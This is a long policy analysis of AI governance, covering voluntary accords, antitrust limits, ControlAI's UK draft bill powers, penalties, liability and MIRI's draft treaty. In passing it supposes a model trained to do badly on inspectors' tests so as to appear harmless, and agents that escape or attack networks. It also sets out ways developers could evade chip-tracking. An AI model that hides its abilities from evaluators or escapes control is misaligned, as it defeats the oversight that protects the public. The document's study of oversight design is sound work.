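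But this works only if each developer can see what the other is doing, and AI research inside a company is easy to hide. The truce also fails if one developer believes that the next round will be the last, for example because automated research would put the winner permanently out of reach, and that is when supporters of a ban most want restraint.

The model can also be wrong in the other direction. If an executive believes that racing could well kill everyone, including her, the 12 in the table is far too high, and she may hold back even if her rival does not. If she thinks her rival is reckless and her own company is careful, she may feel justified in racing, and she would think a penalty that binds only her company makes matters worse. A third developer that ignores the rule, perhaps in another country, would also change the calculation.

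### Where law and promise differ

| | White House Accord | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Six companies that chose to sign | Every developer within the law's definition and reach |
| Content | Controls that the companies largely drafted | Whatever a legislature will pass, including limits on development |
| Checking | An auditor hired by each company, reporting to its board | A regulator that can demand documents and, in the EU, test the model |
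| Sanctions | None | Fines, and in some laws withdrawal of a model or prosecution |
| Speed of revision | Days or weeks | Usually months or years |
| Democratic authority | An elected president and six companies | An elected legislature |

The right-hand column describes what a law can do, but many laws do less. For example, California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the Accord promises more than the statute on that point. The comparison depends on the particular texts, because a weak law may achieve less than a promise that a company takes seriously.

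The clearest advantage of a law is that it can cover developers that never sign a voluntary commitment, which are the ones a regulator would most want to inspect. Companies that sign safety promises tend to be the ones already inclined to keep them. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

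Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the company that makes them and let the public check the results. The Accord does poorly on all three. It sets precise dates in December but specifies little about how good the controls must be. It applies the same four layers to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to OpenAI. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which may keep their findings private.

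It matters who has the authority to set limits on AI, because a loss of control would harm many people who have never used AI products. A company that writes its own safety framework in effect decides how much risk those people must accept, and they can't vote out its directors. Legislators can also make bad decisions about risk, but they have to make them in public, and voters can replace them.

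### What voluntary rules do well

Zuckerberg's idea became a signed text in about a week, whereas New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and a weaker version takes effect in January 2027. A company can also respond in days when a new kind of failure appears, as happened in July. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI was monitoring everything its agents did, including their written reasoning, and had begun requiring models to pass an alignment test before internal use, though no US law requires either measure.

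The people who write voluntary commitments also know the systems. A legislator choosing a test for dangerous autonomy in 2023 would probably have picked the wrong one, and a statute would have kept it in force for years. Companies could try several tests and drop those that stopped working. Their safety frameworks then gave lawmakers in California and New York an existing practice to make compulsory.

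Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed this year to let the Commerce Department's testing centre assess early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. If Congress ever makes such tests compulsory, the centre will already know how long the tests take and how much access they require.

Being able to change voluntary commitments quickly also has a drawback, because a company can weaken its own promise overnight but can't do that to a law. A sensible division would put into law the duties that companies should keep even under commercial pressure, such as giving testers access, reporting incidents and stopping when a regulator orders it. It would leave the choice of tests to documents that experts can revise.

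### The antitrust problem

In the United States, it may be illegal for two AI developers to agree to slow down together, even if both want to. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay new products looks very much like such an agreement. Good intentions are a poor defence, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that the Act does not let defendants argue that competition itself is dangerous. In that case, the Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and said it was protecting public safety.

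On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The case looks difficult to win because courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. Even so, a company's lawyers might now advise its chief executive to say less about slowing down.

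Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on the kind of work. Sharing a method for detecting a misbehaving agent carries little risk, and so should the Accord's regular meetings on best practice if the companies discuss nothing else. But an agreement not to train models above a certain size carries a great deal of legal risk.

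In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to its questions about the problem. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on a slower pace could also use their meetings to keep prices up or newcomers out. With guidance, companies would know what the government's own lawyers will tolerate, but private plaintiffs, like the subscribers in September, could still sue for triple damages.

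A statute avoids most of this difficulty. Companies that slow down because Congress requires it do not need to agree on anything among themselves. US courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for legislation, so the six signatories could jointly ask Congress for a limit on automated research that they might not be allowed to adopt together in private.

### Developers who ask for binding rules

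Amodei has asked for the most regulation, including a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he proposed in December. He signed the Accord but called it only "a start", Basu reported. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, before it became law.

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he made another voluntary commitment, saying that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

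Zuckerberg also called the Accord a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. By signing that sentence, Meta, Google and Nvidia asked for much less than Amodei did, because it names no date and no power that a government should have. David Sacks, by contrast, treated the job as done and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

A developer can gain from regulation that it already satisfies and its smaller rivals do not, so companies' requests for regulation are not always selfless. Companies also risk little by making them while Congress seems unlikely to act. Support for a particular bill is better evidence that a company is willing to be regulated, especially if the bill would let officials stop the company's own models. SB 53 does not give officials that power, and Hashim judged the draft that Anthropic circulated in October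 to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

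## How would a regulator detect and stop violations?

A developer that breaks a ban on superintelligence, or on unsupervised AI research, will probably do so inside its own buildings, where outsiders can't see. A regulator has to find out early enough to stop the work, and penalties have to be heavy enough to discourage other developers. ControlAI's UK draft sets out detailed powers to detect, stop and penalise violations. It gives them to the Home Secretary, who could delegate them to another public body but would remain responsible for their use.

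### Tracing the computing power

Under clause 12 of ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could designate companies that supply or control AI chips in the UK, starting with those that have a large share of the country's capacity. Each designated company would keep a register of customers and regularly report its total capacity and the share that went to each large customer. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it knew or suspected was using its chips to commit an offence.

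This would work best against a large training run in one place. The laboratory in the earlier example needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, which would take about 13,900 chips running continuously, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Few customers rent that many, so a return that showed such a customer could lead officials to the laboratory before the run ended.

But the returns name only customers above a set share of a supplier's capacity. If the laboratory rented its 13,900 chips from a supplier with 400,000, it would use about 3.5% of that capacity and fall below a 5% reporting threshold. The laboratory could also rent about 700 chips from each of twenty smaller suppliers. Their registers would still list it, but officials would have to request all twenty and notice that the customers were connected. The threshold would be harder to avoid if it were a fixed number of chips and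 officials applied it to each customer's total across all suppliers.

Spreading the work across sites is technically difficult because chips training one model must keep exchanging results, and the links between sites are slow. It is becoming easier. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which eight groups of chips trained a language model about as well as usual while communicating 500 times less. They tested it on small models, so the result did not show that a frontier developer could do the same.

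Another weakness of Clause 12 is that it doesn't require suppliers to ask what the work is for or confirm that the customer is genuine. Money-laundering rules require banks to do more, including finding out who really owns a company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Similar checks in Britain would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. A supplier could also watch for signs of a large training run, such as thousands of chips working continuously for weeks, without reading the customer's data.

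A developer with its own data centres might count as a supplier because it "controls" chips. But its customer register could be empty, and its return would show how much capacity it had, not how it used that capacity. The Home Secretary therefore couldn't find out from clause 12 whether the developer was using an unreleased model to run its research.

A regulator that counts chips would also miss improvements in algorithms. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 13,900 chips today would need only about 500 after three years, and many ordinary businesses could rent that many.

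A London laboratory could also rent chips in Norway. It could still commit an offence under clause 38 if a substantial part of the work, including its organisation, took place in Britain. But a Norwegian supplier would probably have no duty to tell the Home Office.

### Audits and surprise inspections

The UK draft does not require regular outside audits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent checks on safety claims and a legal right of access to models among ten gaps in British safety rules.

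An auditor who spends weeks inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic, can notice things no supplier would see, including the effect of better methods. But she depends heavily on the records she receives, and could easily miss a project the company kept out of them.

The AI minister told MPs in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to unreleased models for the AI Security Institute (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). At the time, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A government that has to negotiate for access may be reluctant to annoy the companies that grant it.

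Clause 25 of the UK draft would replace consent with "challenge inspections", a term from the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Inspectors could visit any business with monitoring duties under the Act, even if they suspected nothing. They could also visit anyone they had reasonable grounds to suspect of the main offences. They could enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy data and demand explanations, all without a warrant or advance notice.

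Inspectors could also test a model in private, by ordering the company not to watch or record the test. This would make it harder for the company to learn the questions and train its next model to do badly on them and appear harmless. But the model would probably run on the company's computers, so inspectors would need to make sure that nothing was recording the test. They would also need to check the model against the training logs, in case the company had given them an older or weaker version.

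The clause also gives inspectors no power to force their way in. An executive who refused entry would risk up to two years in prison for obstruction, but one who feared a life sentence for the main offence might accept that risk to gain time to move the files. Inspectors should be able to get a warrant within hours and return with the police.

### Reports from inside the company

Engineers can see violations that no supplier's register could show, such as AI agents running experiments overnight without approval. Clause 24 would require the Home Secretary to set up secure, anonymised channels for reporting them and to make retaliation a crime.

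The engineer also needs protection from prosecution, because clause 22 treats anyone who takes part in another person's offence as guilty of it. She might have to incriminate herself to report her employer. Clause 24 offers immunity to people who act in good faith and take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, but only from prosecution "under this Part", which means Part 4. The offences of building superintelligence and of automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, clause 24 would leave her exposed to a life sentence for the work she had reported. The drafters surely meant the immunity to cover the whole Act, and should amend the clause to make that explicit.

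The Act would take effect three months after it became law, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the protections, so engineers could face the new offences without the new immunity for up to three months.

Clause 23 would protect companies that report accidents, provided they had taken prescribed precautions. This partly answers the worry that a law would punish honest testing. The clause would also reduce the liability of someone who gave useful information about another person's offence before becoming a suspect. Competition authorities make a similar offer to cartel members. The first to confess can escape a fine, and each member fears that another will confess first.

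The offer may work less well inside an AI company, where colleagues often own shares that would lose value if the project stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission deals with this by paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. The UK draft offers no reward. Even a much smaller percentage could be worth more than an engineer's shares, although a reward would also encourage some weak or false reports.

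Automation may also reduce the number of possible whistleblowers. If AI agents do most of the research, only a few people may know enough to report a violation, and they are likely to be the senior staff who chose to automate the work.

| Way of escaping notice | Suppliers' registers | Audits and inspections | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | Usually miss it | Can find the contracts and payments in the British office | Likely to know |
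| Spreading work over many sites | Show separate pieces that officials must connect | Can find the software that coordinates the sites | Likely to know |
| Using an unreleased model internally | Miss it | Can find it in logs, if the company has not hidden them | Best placed to see it |
| Small gains from better algorithms | Miss them | A long audit can measure the total; a short visit probably can't | Know about them, but may not think them reportable |

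### Ordering a developer to stop

Under clause 26 of the UK draft, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed both that a developer had broken the Act or was likely to, and that carrying on risked contributing to superintelligence. The notice could stop a training run or forbid the use of particular chips. The clause sets no maximum length for a suspension and does not require the Home Secretary to tell Parliament.

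Under Clause 29, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to stop or change a developer's work even if the developer has obeyed the law. This power would apply if one of the precursor skills, such as hacking, reaches or approaches a level that poses a material risk to national security. For example, if the AI Security Institute reported that a new model could break into defended networks without help, the Home Secretary could halt its use in Britain without first proving that anyone had been reckless.

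An emergency direction lasts up to six months. The Home Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must review the evidence and give Parliament reasons each time. The Home Secretary must also consider whether something less restrictive would work.

It seems right that an emergency direction needs no breach of the law, because a careful developer can produce a dangerous model by accident. The weaker safeguards on suspension notices are harder to justify. A minister who expected opposition in Parliament could issue a long suspension notice instead, as long as the developer seemed likely to break some part of the Act. Suspension notices under clause 26 should have the same six-month limit as emergency directions.

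Anyone who ignored either order could go to prison for up to two years. This is a light sentence for an executive close to finishing a system that might be worth hundreds of billions of pounds. The regulator would also want a practical way to cut off access to the chips, for instance by sending a notice to the cloud supplier as well as the developer.

### The "kill switch" amendment

Sobel (2026) proposed a power to shut down data centres, or particular AI systems running in them, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Eleven other MPs signed the amendment, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. According to ControlAI, Sobel told The Telegraph that the gap between the threats and Britain's preparedness was "untenable".

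A minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that:

- somebody or something had compromised an important computer network
- an AI system in use at a data centre had caused or contributed to this
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services

The minister would not have to show that a superintelligence was involved. The amendment uses its definition of the term only for six-monthly reports to Parliament on possible causes of an emergency. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and practise shutting down.

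The power would come too late for some emergencies, because it could be used only after a network has been compromised. It would also not cover many unreleased models, because the AI system has to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. That would exclude a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Clause 29 of ControlAI's draft has neither limit.

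The amendment did not get through the Commons. On 16 June MPs voted on three other amendments, rejected them all and passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Members of the Lords later took up the idea. In September the Cabinet Office rejected it, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*.

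The government rejected the kill switch, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a similar objection from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that superintelligences built in the US would still "steamroll" Britain. Both are right that the switch would be little use against a model running in Virginia. But if agents on rented chips in Slough were attacking British hospitals, shutting those chips down would at least stop those agents. The switch would be worth having for that smaller danger, provided the minister shut down only the AI system where possible, since shutting down a whole data centre could also take the hospitals' own records offline.

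A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. In October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and sanction them if they refuse.

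The bill had still not passed at the end of November, but the Prime Minister's Office promised that it would. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The power Smith describes, to demand tests, could still exist without a general duty to test, but Reynolds's comments suggest that ministers would use it sparingly.

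### Seizing and destroying a model

If a developer were convicted of building superintelligence or automating AI research, a UK court would have to order the developer to forfeit everything relevant to the offence, including the model, its copies, the training data, the source code and the hardware. The court would then have to order all of it destroyed, except anything investigators needed as evidence.

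A trial could take years, and the dangerous files would still exist during that time. A preservation notice under clause 27 could require the developer to keep them as evidence. It would be safest to store one encrypted copy offline and delete the others immediately, but the draft does not provide for this.

Destroying the hardware also seems wasteful. At £25,000 each, the laboratory's 13,900 chips would be worth about £350 million, and a hospital or university could use them for lawful work. The danger comes from the model and the methods, so the court should be allowed to sell the chips.

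Destruction works only if officials find every copy, which may be possible for a closely guarded model but not for an open-weight one.

### Would the penalties deter anyone?

Under the UK draft, an individual who developed or ran a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

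A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from the violation, as in the earlier game between two developers. Suppose a company has a turnover of £40 billion, a maximum fine of £4 billion and a 25% chance of being caught. Its expected fine is £1 billion, so it would gain on average from any violation worth more than that. Daily fines of £5.5 million could add £2 billion over a year-long offence, which would raise the expected fine to £1.5 billion. Deterring a violation worth £20 billion would take a fine of £80 billion, which is twice the company's turnover and probably more than it could pay.

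The maximum fine is even less adequate for new companies. A start-up that had raised £3 billion but sold nothing could be fined only £18 million, or 0.6% of that sum.

If officials also stop the project and destroy the model, the company keeps the gain only if it escapes detection. The fine then deters a violation when *p* × fine is greater than (1 − *p*) × gain, where *p* is the chance of detection. The table shows the largest gain that a £4 billion fine would deter.

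| Chance of detection | Fine alone | Fine and loss of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £1 billion | £1.3 billion |
| 50% | £2 billion | £4 billion |
| 75% | £3 billion | £12 billion |
| 90% | £3.6 billion | £36 billion |

At a 25% chance of detection, doubling the fine would raise the last figure from £1.3 billion to only £2.7 billion, while tripling the chance of detection would raise it to £12 billion. A government with an enforcement budget should therefore hire inspectors and reward whistleblowers before it debates the maximum fine. These figures assume that officials catch the company before it profits. If they catch it later, only the "fine alone" column applies.

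A later fine or conviction cannot undo an irreversible harm, such as the escape of a model that nobody can shut down. Even a large fine will not deter an executive who underestimates that danger, because she will not take it into account when making decisions.

Unlike a fine, a prison sentence can't be passed on to shareholders. The US bill would allow sentences of up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of the evidence on deterrence that the certainty of being caught discourages crime much more than the length of the sentence. Most of that evidence concerns ordinary crime, but executives with good lawyers may be even more inclined to bet on avoiding conviction.

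Sanders and Casar would also subject companies to what they call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving the company. This avoids the problem of fines that are too small to deter violations. But prosecutors may hesitate to use it against a company whose models run in thousands of businesses. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a 2002 conviction that the Supreme Court overturned only in 2005. Congress would also have to stop rivals from hiring the dissolved company's researchers to continue their work.

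Ignoring the prescribed precautions, a smaller offence in the UK draft, may carry no penalty because of a wrong cross-reference. The offence is in clause 13(9), but clause 20, which sets the fine, refers to clause 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review a document.

### Liability and insurance

Civil liability would let victims claim compensation without waiting for a prosecutor. In most accident cases, victims must show that someone was careless, but under strict liability they need to show only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. This would help people harmed by AI, who would struggle to prove which decision in a long training process was careless.

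In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. This liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Developers of systems that lacked one of the three traits could qualify for ordinary liability instead, which would give them a financial reason to build narrower AI.

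Strict liability, unlike a ban, does not require a regulator to discover the work in advance. A company that can't tell whether its model is safe would have to weigh possible legal claims against expected profits, and its suppliers would want to know what they were helping to build. Strict liability is a good remedy for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim was identifiable and the harm was limited.

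Compulsory insurance would ensure that money was available to pay for damage, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge more for weak security. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there is no record of losses from superintelligence. US law has required operators of nuclear power stations to carry insurance since 1957, but it also caps what they must pay after an accident, partly because private insurers would not cover an unlimited loss.

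A company can't pay out more than it has. If it is worth £300 billion and its model causes £2 trillion of damage, victims can recover at most 15% of their losses. If nobody survives to sue, the company pays nothing. Liability is therefore weakest against the disaster that a ban is supposed to prevent.

As a partial answer, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked a much larger one. Suppose an escaped agent does £10 million of damage, and the court finds that the same conduct carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a £1 trillion disaster. The extra damages would be £100 million. Developers would then pay for the risk before a disaster left nobody to collect damages, but experts could disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand. The approach would also fail if the first serious accident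 were the disaster itself. Strict liability is worth having for smaller harms, but it can't replace the power to stop a training run.

### Surveillance, ministers' powers and trade secrets

Registers of who uses AI chips would include hospitals, newspapers and political parties as well as frontier developers. They would record customers' identities, how much they use and any known purposes, but not the data they process. The UK draft lets officials use this information only for functions under the Act or to investigate offences under it. The intrusion seems modest while only large suppliers need to keep registers, but it would become more serious if better algorithms forced the government to track groups of a few hundred chips.

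The objection about ministers' power is stronger. Under the UK draft, the Home Secretary would write many of the detailed rules, send in inspectors and order companies to stop, all without a judge's approval. A company could seek judicial review, but courts tend to defer to ministers on national security. Smith similarly complains that the government's own amendment gave ministers very broad discretion and left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

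Smith also argues that Britain depends on foreign models and already gets some of them late. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. More inspections might raise the UK figure, though Britain has some bargaining power because it hosts major laboratories and has many paying customers.

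Sobel's amendment has better safeguards on this point than ControlAI's draft. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If officials closed premises or switched off systems to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. A sensible law would let the minister act immediately but require a judge to confirm any suspension within, say, two weeks. The judge could hear secret evidence in private. This would not delay an emergency shutdown, and it would make it harder for a minister to punish a company for political reasons.

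Companies also worry about trade secrets. Inspectors must consider the need to protect information that is legally privileged or sensitive for national security, but clause 25 does not mention commercial secrets. The limits on how officials can use information give companies some protection, since an official could not lawfully pass a training method to a rival.

Theft is a bigger danger than misuse by officials. Clause 25 lets inspectors copy any data they find, which could include the model itself, and the government's computers may not be a safe place to keep it. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. In November Burnham ordered an investigation into an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had apparently made possible. Inspectors should test models on the developer's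 premises and leave the files there, unless they have reason to think the developer will hide or destroy them.

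## Can the rules work if other countries do not follow them?

The main objection to national rules is that if one state restrains its developers while others carry on, it gives up the benefits of building advanced AI but still faces the risk. British inspectors have no authority over a data centre in Virginia or Shenzhen, and a superintelligence built there could harm Britain just as badly as one built at home.

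Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, raised this objection in a January debate in the House of Lords (Hansard, 2026). He said North Korea had managed to build nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and large plants that other countries can watch. He thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that the first to build it would probably win everything. He therefore feared a "one-sided moratorium" more than he feared Western development.

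The objection applies differently to large and small countries. Suppose the world's frontier AI work carries a 5% chance of disaster each year, and each country's share of the risk matches its share of the work. If a country with a tenth of the work stops and nobody else changes pace, the chance falls to 4.5%. It may not fall at all if the country's engineers move abroad. A country with 60% of the work could cut the chance to 2% by stopping, but it would also give a rival the lead.

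### How much each kind of rule gives away

The objection is strongest against a national ban. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

A country that bans AI development could still benefit from models built abroad. Under ControlAI's UK draft, British businesses could still buy foreign models that fell short of superintelligence, because most of the draft's offences concern development. Britain would mainly lose the profits and influence that come from building the models. Speaking for the government in the Lords debate, Baroness Lloyd said that "it matters who influences and builds the models". Americans would lose more under the US bill, because it also forbids anyone to possess or use a model with a listed trait.

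An approval regime slows development. If each new American model waited six weeks for approval, and its developer could not start on the successor in the meantime, four models in a row would add up to 24 weeks of delay, nearly all of a six-month lead. The delay would be much smaller if developers could work on the next model while they waited.

Foreign companies would face the same wait before releasing a model in the country, so domestic companies would not fall behind them in the home market. But a regulator can't require a laboratory abroad to get approval before training a model or using it internally. Those two approval requirements protect best against loss of control, and they are also the ones that put domestic developers at a disadvantage.

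The objection mostly doesn't apply to transparency duties, because filing a report hardly slows a developer down. The EU already imposes such duties on any company that sells a frontier model there, wherever the company is based. The remaining risk is that published details might help foreign rivals, which a regulator can reduce by keeping the sensitive parts confidential.

### The case for acting first

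Supporters reply that very few countries matter at present. Scher and colleagues expect that if the US and China both stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. Markham's example of al-Qaeda is also unconvincing for now. The laboratory in the earlier example needs about 13,900 advanced chips for its training run, and a terrorist group could not easily buy or house them. Such a group could more plausibly steal a finished model, which is a reason to improve security with or without a ban.

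A second reply is Lord Browne's argument that no state gains from a system nobody can control. The argument won't persuade a government that expects to keep control, and even a worried government may prefer to gamble on its own system rather than its rival's. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, cited more limited support from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

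Domestic law can also make a treaty easier to reach. A state that already registers its chips and tests its models has trained inspectors, and it can show other governments that the rules work. Lord Hunt gave the example of the British committee on embryo research chaired by Mary Warnock, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The limit became an international standard. But a country that ignored it gained no military advantage, so the example is weak evidence of how China or the US would respond to a British ban on superintelligence.

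The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more useful example. It did not have universal membership until 2009, although Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that every country signed it within two years. It worked partly because it took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Its members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

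A national ban could copy the first of these features by taking effect only once states with, say, two-thirds of the world's advanced chips had adopted equivalent laws. No country would then have to stop alone. But every country could wait for the others, so light duties such as registration and incident reporting should start at once. ControlAI's draft has no such condition.

### MIRI's draft treaty

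Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted the most detailed plan for a joint halt. It has 15 articles and no end date, and they think the halt might last for decades. The US and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other members. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. The technical body's director could lower the limits immediately in response to an urgent danger, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

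Training runs would be monitored from 10²² FLOP and banned from 10²⁴. Between the two, a developer would have to hand over its code and give supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. A protein model on the scale of AlphaFold would fall just below this range, but one ten times larger would need both inspectors' approval, even at a British university. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

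Because better methods can replace computing power, the draft would also restrict research. The restricted subjects include:

- ways to make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites
- more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them

Some of this research would be illegal, and some would continue under supervision. Parties could not fund, publish or teach the illegal research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so such monitoring is at least conceivable. They acknowledge that this would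 still severely restrict scientific freedom.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

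Under MIRI's draft, a party that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then ask for an inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, and its first two members, the US and China, are the countries most likely to need inspecting, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. MIRI's draft should copy that rule, although the council would need more than two members to apply it.

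The penalties start with closer monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, a party could sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. This might deter a small country, but China and the US both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to accept an air strike on its own territory because of a promise in a treaty. The draft would also allow strikes on countries that never joined. It bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers would deny that this right covers a strike on a data centre before any armed attack had happened.

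A party could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters. A superpower determined to leave would probably ignore that condition. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but neither military would readily agree to that.

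### What Britain could do in 2027

Part 5 of the UK draft is much less specific than MIRI's plan. Under clause 32, the Home Secretary would have to "seek to secure" an international agreement that bans superintelligence, restricts its precursors and includes inspections. The government could comply without reaching an agreement, as long as it tried. Clause 33 would make Britain host or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year. It requires talks with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but does not mention China.

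| | MIRI's draft | Part 5 of the UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US and China, each with a veto | Left to negotiation |
| Limits | Set out in FLOP, chips and research subjects | None set out |
| Verification | Registers, inspectors, monitored data centres | "A reasonable degree of assurance" |
| Countries that stay out | No AI chips, and possible attack if they pursue superintelligence | Unspecified measures to persuade them to join |

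Clause 34 of the UK draft requires plans for responding to a superintelligence developed in another country, and ministers would have to test them every six months. The plans would cover the armed forces, essential services and messages to the public. They could help Britain cope with an emergency, but the Act's offences would not apply to the foreign project.

*More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham in September wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". The G20 is a good place to start because it includes the US, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so in 2027 it could probably produce at most a shared statement and a mandate for negotiations.

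A coalition without the US and China could not halt frontier development by agreement among its members, since most of that work happens in those two countries. It might have leverage if it included the countries that make the equipment for making AI chips, but it is unclear whether the Netherlands or South Korea would risk a major industry for this purpose. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not in the G20, and China would object to its signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

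### How inspectors would check

Verification is easiest when a chip is new. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies very few essential suppliers: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a declared data centre.

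At the data centre, inspectors would compare the serial numbers with the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a further check called power accounting. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them should draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. If the site draws 10 megawatts and cooling uses 1, about 2 megawatts are unexplained. Inspectors should look for the equipment using that power, which could be nearly 3,000 undeclared chips.

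Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could fit cables too slow for training but fast enough to run models. Training methods that need less communication between chips, such as DiLoCo, could weaken this check, so MIRI would restrict research on them.

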